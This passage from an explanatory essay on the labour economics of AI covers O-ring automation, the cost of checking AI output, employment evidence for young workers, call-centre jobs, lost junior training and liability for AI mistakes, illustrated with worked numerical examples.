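These projections are preliminary. They depend on asking an AI research tool which tasks each industry had automated in each year, a measurement the researchers call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, since damaging one link can be enough to break the chain.

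#### Why a half-automated worker can earn more

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of one task multiplies the value of the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of her day is the four qualities multiplied together. That value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If AI takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as she did, she can spend four hours on each of the others, and the value rises to 4 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 64. Her pay could rise even though AI now does half her job. But if AI did its two tasks at a quality of only 0.5, the value would fall to 4, because poor work on some tasks reduces the value of the others.

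Most studies of AI and employment rank occupations by some measure of how many of their tasks AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that predictions of job losses based on such measures are too high when tasks depend on one another in this way.

### If machines do the checking too

In the last column of the weak-links table, checking is no longer scarce, and the 25 units paid for it go to whoever owns the checking AI, or to customers if competition drives down the price of checking. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, describes the same turning point for work in general, with demand for people rising while some steps of a complex task still need them, then falling once machines can do every step.

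Catalini and colleagues partly avoid this objection by definition. Once a machine can measure a check, as with a software test, they count it as ordinary production instead of checking. What they still call checking is therefore always work that machines can't do. This definition makes it hard to refute the claim that checking will stay scarce, and it leaves open how much checking there will be.

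When AI checks AI, their model reduces trust to account for shared blind spots. They don't estimate the size of this reduction, but it matters a great deal to the consultancy. An AI reviewer that misses 20 per cent of errors would let through 18 of the 89 wrong reports, and the unchecked reports would go from a net loss of $267,000 to a net gain of $585,000. If shared blind spots made it miss 80 per cent, 71 would get through, and the company and its clients together would still lose $51,000.

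#### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21 per cent.

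Under the break-even rule for checking, a client with a project that takes a professional ten hours gains from trying AI at a 2.5 per cent success rate only if prompting and checking take less than 15 minutes. At 41.3 per cent, the limit is a little over four hours. AI is now worth using for many more projects, but the client still has to find out which four in ten results are good enough. Demand for checking is probably higher now than when AI failed at nearly everything, and higher than it would be if AI failed at almost nothing.

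The index covers complete projects that people can do remotely, so it is weak evidence about nursing or construction. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year makes Jones and Tonetti's slower projection look doubtful for work done at a screen.

### Who has lost work so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million of the workers on those payrolls each month up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

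They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

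A measure like this counts some people twice. If exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and five of them take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, the exposed group falls to 95 and the other rises to 105. That is a gap of nearly 10 per cent, although nobody is out of work. The 19 per cent therefore measures how far employment in the two groups has diverged, and the number of young people without jobs because of AI could be much smaller than it suggests.

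The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, while base pay hardly changed. Using records of what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to it, and held steady or rose where they mostly work alongside it. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they report that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice. Both findings fit the prediction that pay and work will move from measurable tasks to experience.

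#### The case against blaming AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats an earlier version of their results as "direct evidence" that AI is breaking the training of young workers, a stronger claim than they make.

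A review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive. It cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, at about the time interest rates rose. Frank and colleagues found something similar. Using a government survey, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations, though the survey is too small to reveal much about narrow age groups.

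Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. In their August revision, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. An explanation based on interest rates alone is therefore weaker than it was a year ago. A general slump in demand for young graduates is harder to rule out, because it would look much like this. But AI could also cause such a slump if it is best at what graduates learn in college.

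Employers' accounts don't settle whether AI is reducing hiring. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. It also cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of American firms used AI. Danish records showing flat pay don't settle the question either, because an average across all ages could hide a fall in hiring among the youngest workers.

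#### Call centres

Call centres ought to show the effect of AI early, because checking takes little time when a customer soon knows whether the refund arrived. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

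A fall of about 5 per cent in nearly three years is modest for an occupation that seems so well suited to AI. The industry was still growing in the Philippines, one of its main centres. The local industry association put the number of workers added there in 2025 at about 60,000, though this includes other outsourced office work (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026).

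### Where the next checkers come from

People usually learn to judge a kind of work by doing it. A junior analyst who has built fifty forecasts has made most of the common mistakes herself and recognises them in other people's. If AI builds the forecasts, the company saves her time now but may have nobody to check forecasts in ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their simplest version, experience changes each year by

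**hours of real work + hours of simulated practice − the share of past experience that fades**

Suppose the consultancy's juniors used to get 800 hours of real work a year, and a tenth of anyone's experience fades each year. Experience then settles at 8,000 hours. If AI cuts real work to 200 hours a year, experience eventually falls to 2,000 hours, but after ten years it is still about 4,200. In the model, checking time is inversely proportional to experience, so at that point each check would take 1.9 times as long, and the number of reports checked each month would fall from 110 to 58. The loss would be so gradual that it would hardly show in company accounts during the first few years.

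The company could make up the difference with 600 hours a year of simulated practice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) reports Catalini's hope that practising with AI could compress years of experience into months. But he and his co-authors also accept that if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, it can automate that task too. Simulation can teach people only what is already known.

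#### Careers that pay too late

Training can fail even if neither employers nor workers are short-sighted. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a career in which people do junior work first and senior work later. Machines that do junior work lower junior wages, but they also raise senior wages because each senior has more junior work to build on.

In the next table, senior work accounts for 60 per cent of the value of output, and a dollar earned late in a career is worth two-thirds of a dollar earned at the start. The wages follow the paper's formulas, with the interest rate held fixed.

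| | No automation | Machine 10% cheaper than a junior | Machine half the price of a junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior wage | $40,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Senior wage | $60,000 | $64,400 | $95,200 |
| Value of the career at the start | $80,000 | $78,900 | $83,500 |

When the machine is only slightly cheaper, the career becomes less attractive, so fewer people start it and the supply of senior workers shrinks. Asriyan and colleagues prove that such automation lowers the economy's output in the long run. When the saving is large, the gain in productivity outweighs this effect. Even if an AI drafts a report for pennies, an hour or two of checking per draft may make the overall saving small enough to lower long-run output.

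The result holds even if nobody makes a mistake. People who are already senior gain because they get the higher wage without having had the lower one. Any policy that prevents the fall in output makes somebody worse off.

Their evidence comes from robots in American industries. In industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged and the pay gap between young and old was wider. In their model, fitted to the American economy, robots still raised total output, but people leaving the workforce cancelled almost all of the gain in GDP. Evidence from robots that weld cars may be a poor guide to the effects of software that writes memos, because people who write memos often go on to judge other people's memos.

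#### Evidence on whether people stop learning

The shortage of entry-level hiring in ADP's data is consistent with the start of the training problem, but the data measure jobs, not ability. Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites, is more direct evidence. It found that trainee surgeons got too little practice through the official route and had to pick up essential skills by "shadow learning" outside it. This supports the worry about lost practice, but also suggests that determined people find other ways to learn. None of these studies measures whether juniors who started work with AI are worse at checking than those who started without it.

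Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, give a reason to worry less. In their model, AI also makes tasks simpler, so less skilled people can do jobs they previously could not. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent and the ratio of high to low wages falls by 24 per cent. People build up less skill because they have fewer demanding tasks to learn from, which slows growth, but they also need less skill.

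This is nearly the opposite of Catalini's prediction that pay will concentrate among a few experts. The main difference is whether AI makes judging work easier as well as producing it. If an ordinary employee with a good AI tool can spot a bad forecast, the missing junior loop does little damage. Althoff and Reichardt's average gain shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent once they allow for how hard less skilled workers find it to adopt AI, although wages still become more equal.

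### Who pays for a mistake nobody looked for

A program can't pay damages, so the cost of its mistake falls on the company that used it, the customer or a third party. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for the report with invented references. In both cases the company that supplied the work paid, whether or not anybody had checked it, but both mistakes were small and easy to prove.

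A client who follows bad advice may not find out for years, and may then be unable to show that the report was to blame. Suppose the consultancy expects to bear only a quarter of the $12,000 that a wrong report costs. It then gains an average of $600 from each unchecked report, so it sends out all 890, gaining $534,000 while its clients lose $801,000. If it had to bear the full cost, it would lose an average of $300 on each unchecked report, and would hold the reports until somebody had checked them.

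Liability also affects what a checker can earn. If the company discards the reports she finds to be wrong, a checked report is worth $900 on average. If the company is liable for all the damage from wrong reports, it won't send any report unchecked, so her two hours of checking are worth up to $900, or $450 an hour. If it is liable for only a quarter of the damage, an unchecked report is still worth $600 to it, so checking adds only $300, or $150 an hour. A shortage of good checkers doesn't raise their pay if companies lose little by going without them.

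Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, along with compulsory insurance and records of what AI systems did. An insurer covering the full damage would have to charge at least $1,200 for each unchecked report, more than the report earns on average. If the company could show that an AI reviewer left only 2 wrong reports in 100, the price could fall to about $240. Evidence of the reviewer's error rate could save the company nearly $1,000 a report, which is why Catalini and colleagues expect good records to be so profitable.

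The same rules could favour large companies. Only firms with a lot of money can promise to cover rare but enormous losses, and the paper predicts that top experts will gather in a few of them. Smaller firms would have to buy insurance or sell work without a guarantee.

Requiring a person to approve everything solves the problem only if she has time to check. If the consultancy's senior staff had to sign all 1,000 reports in their 220 hours, they would have about 13 minutes for each instead of two hours. Every report would be signed, but the person who signed could be blamed for an error she had no realistic chance of finding.
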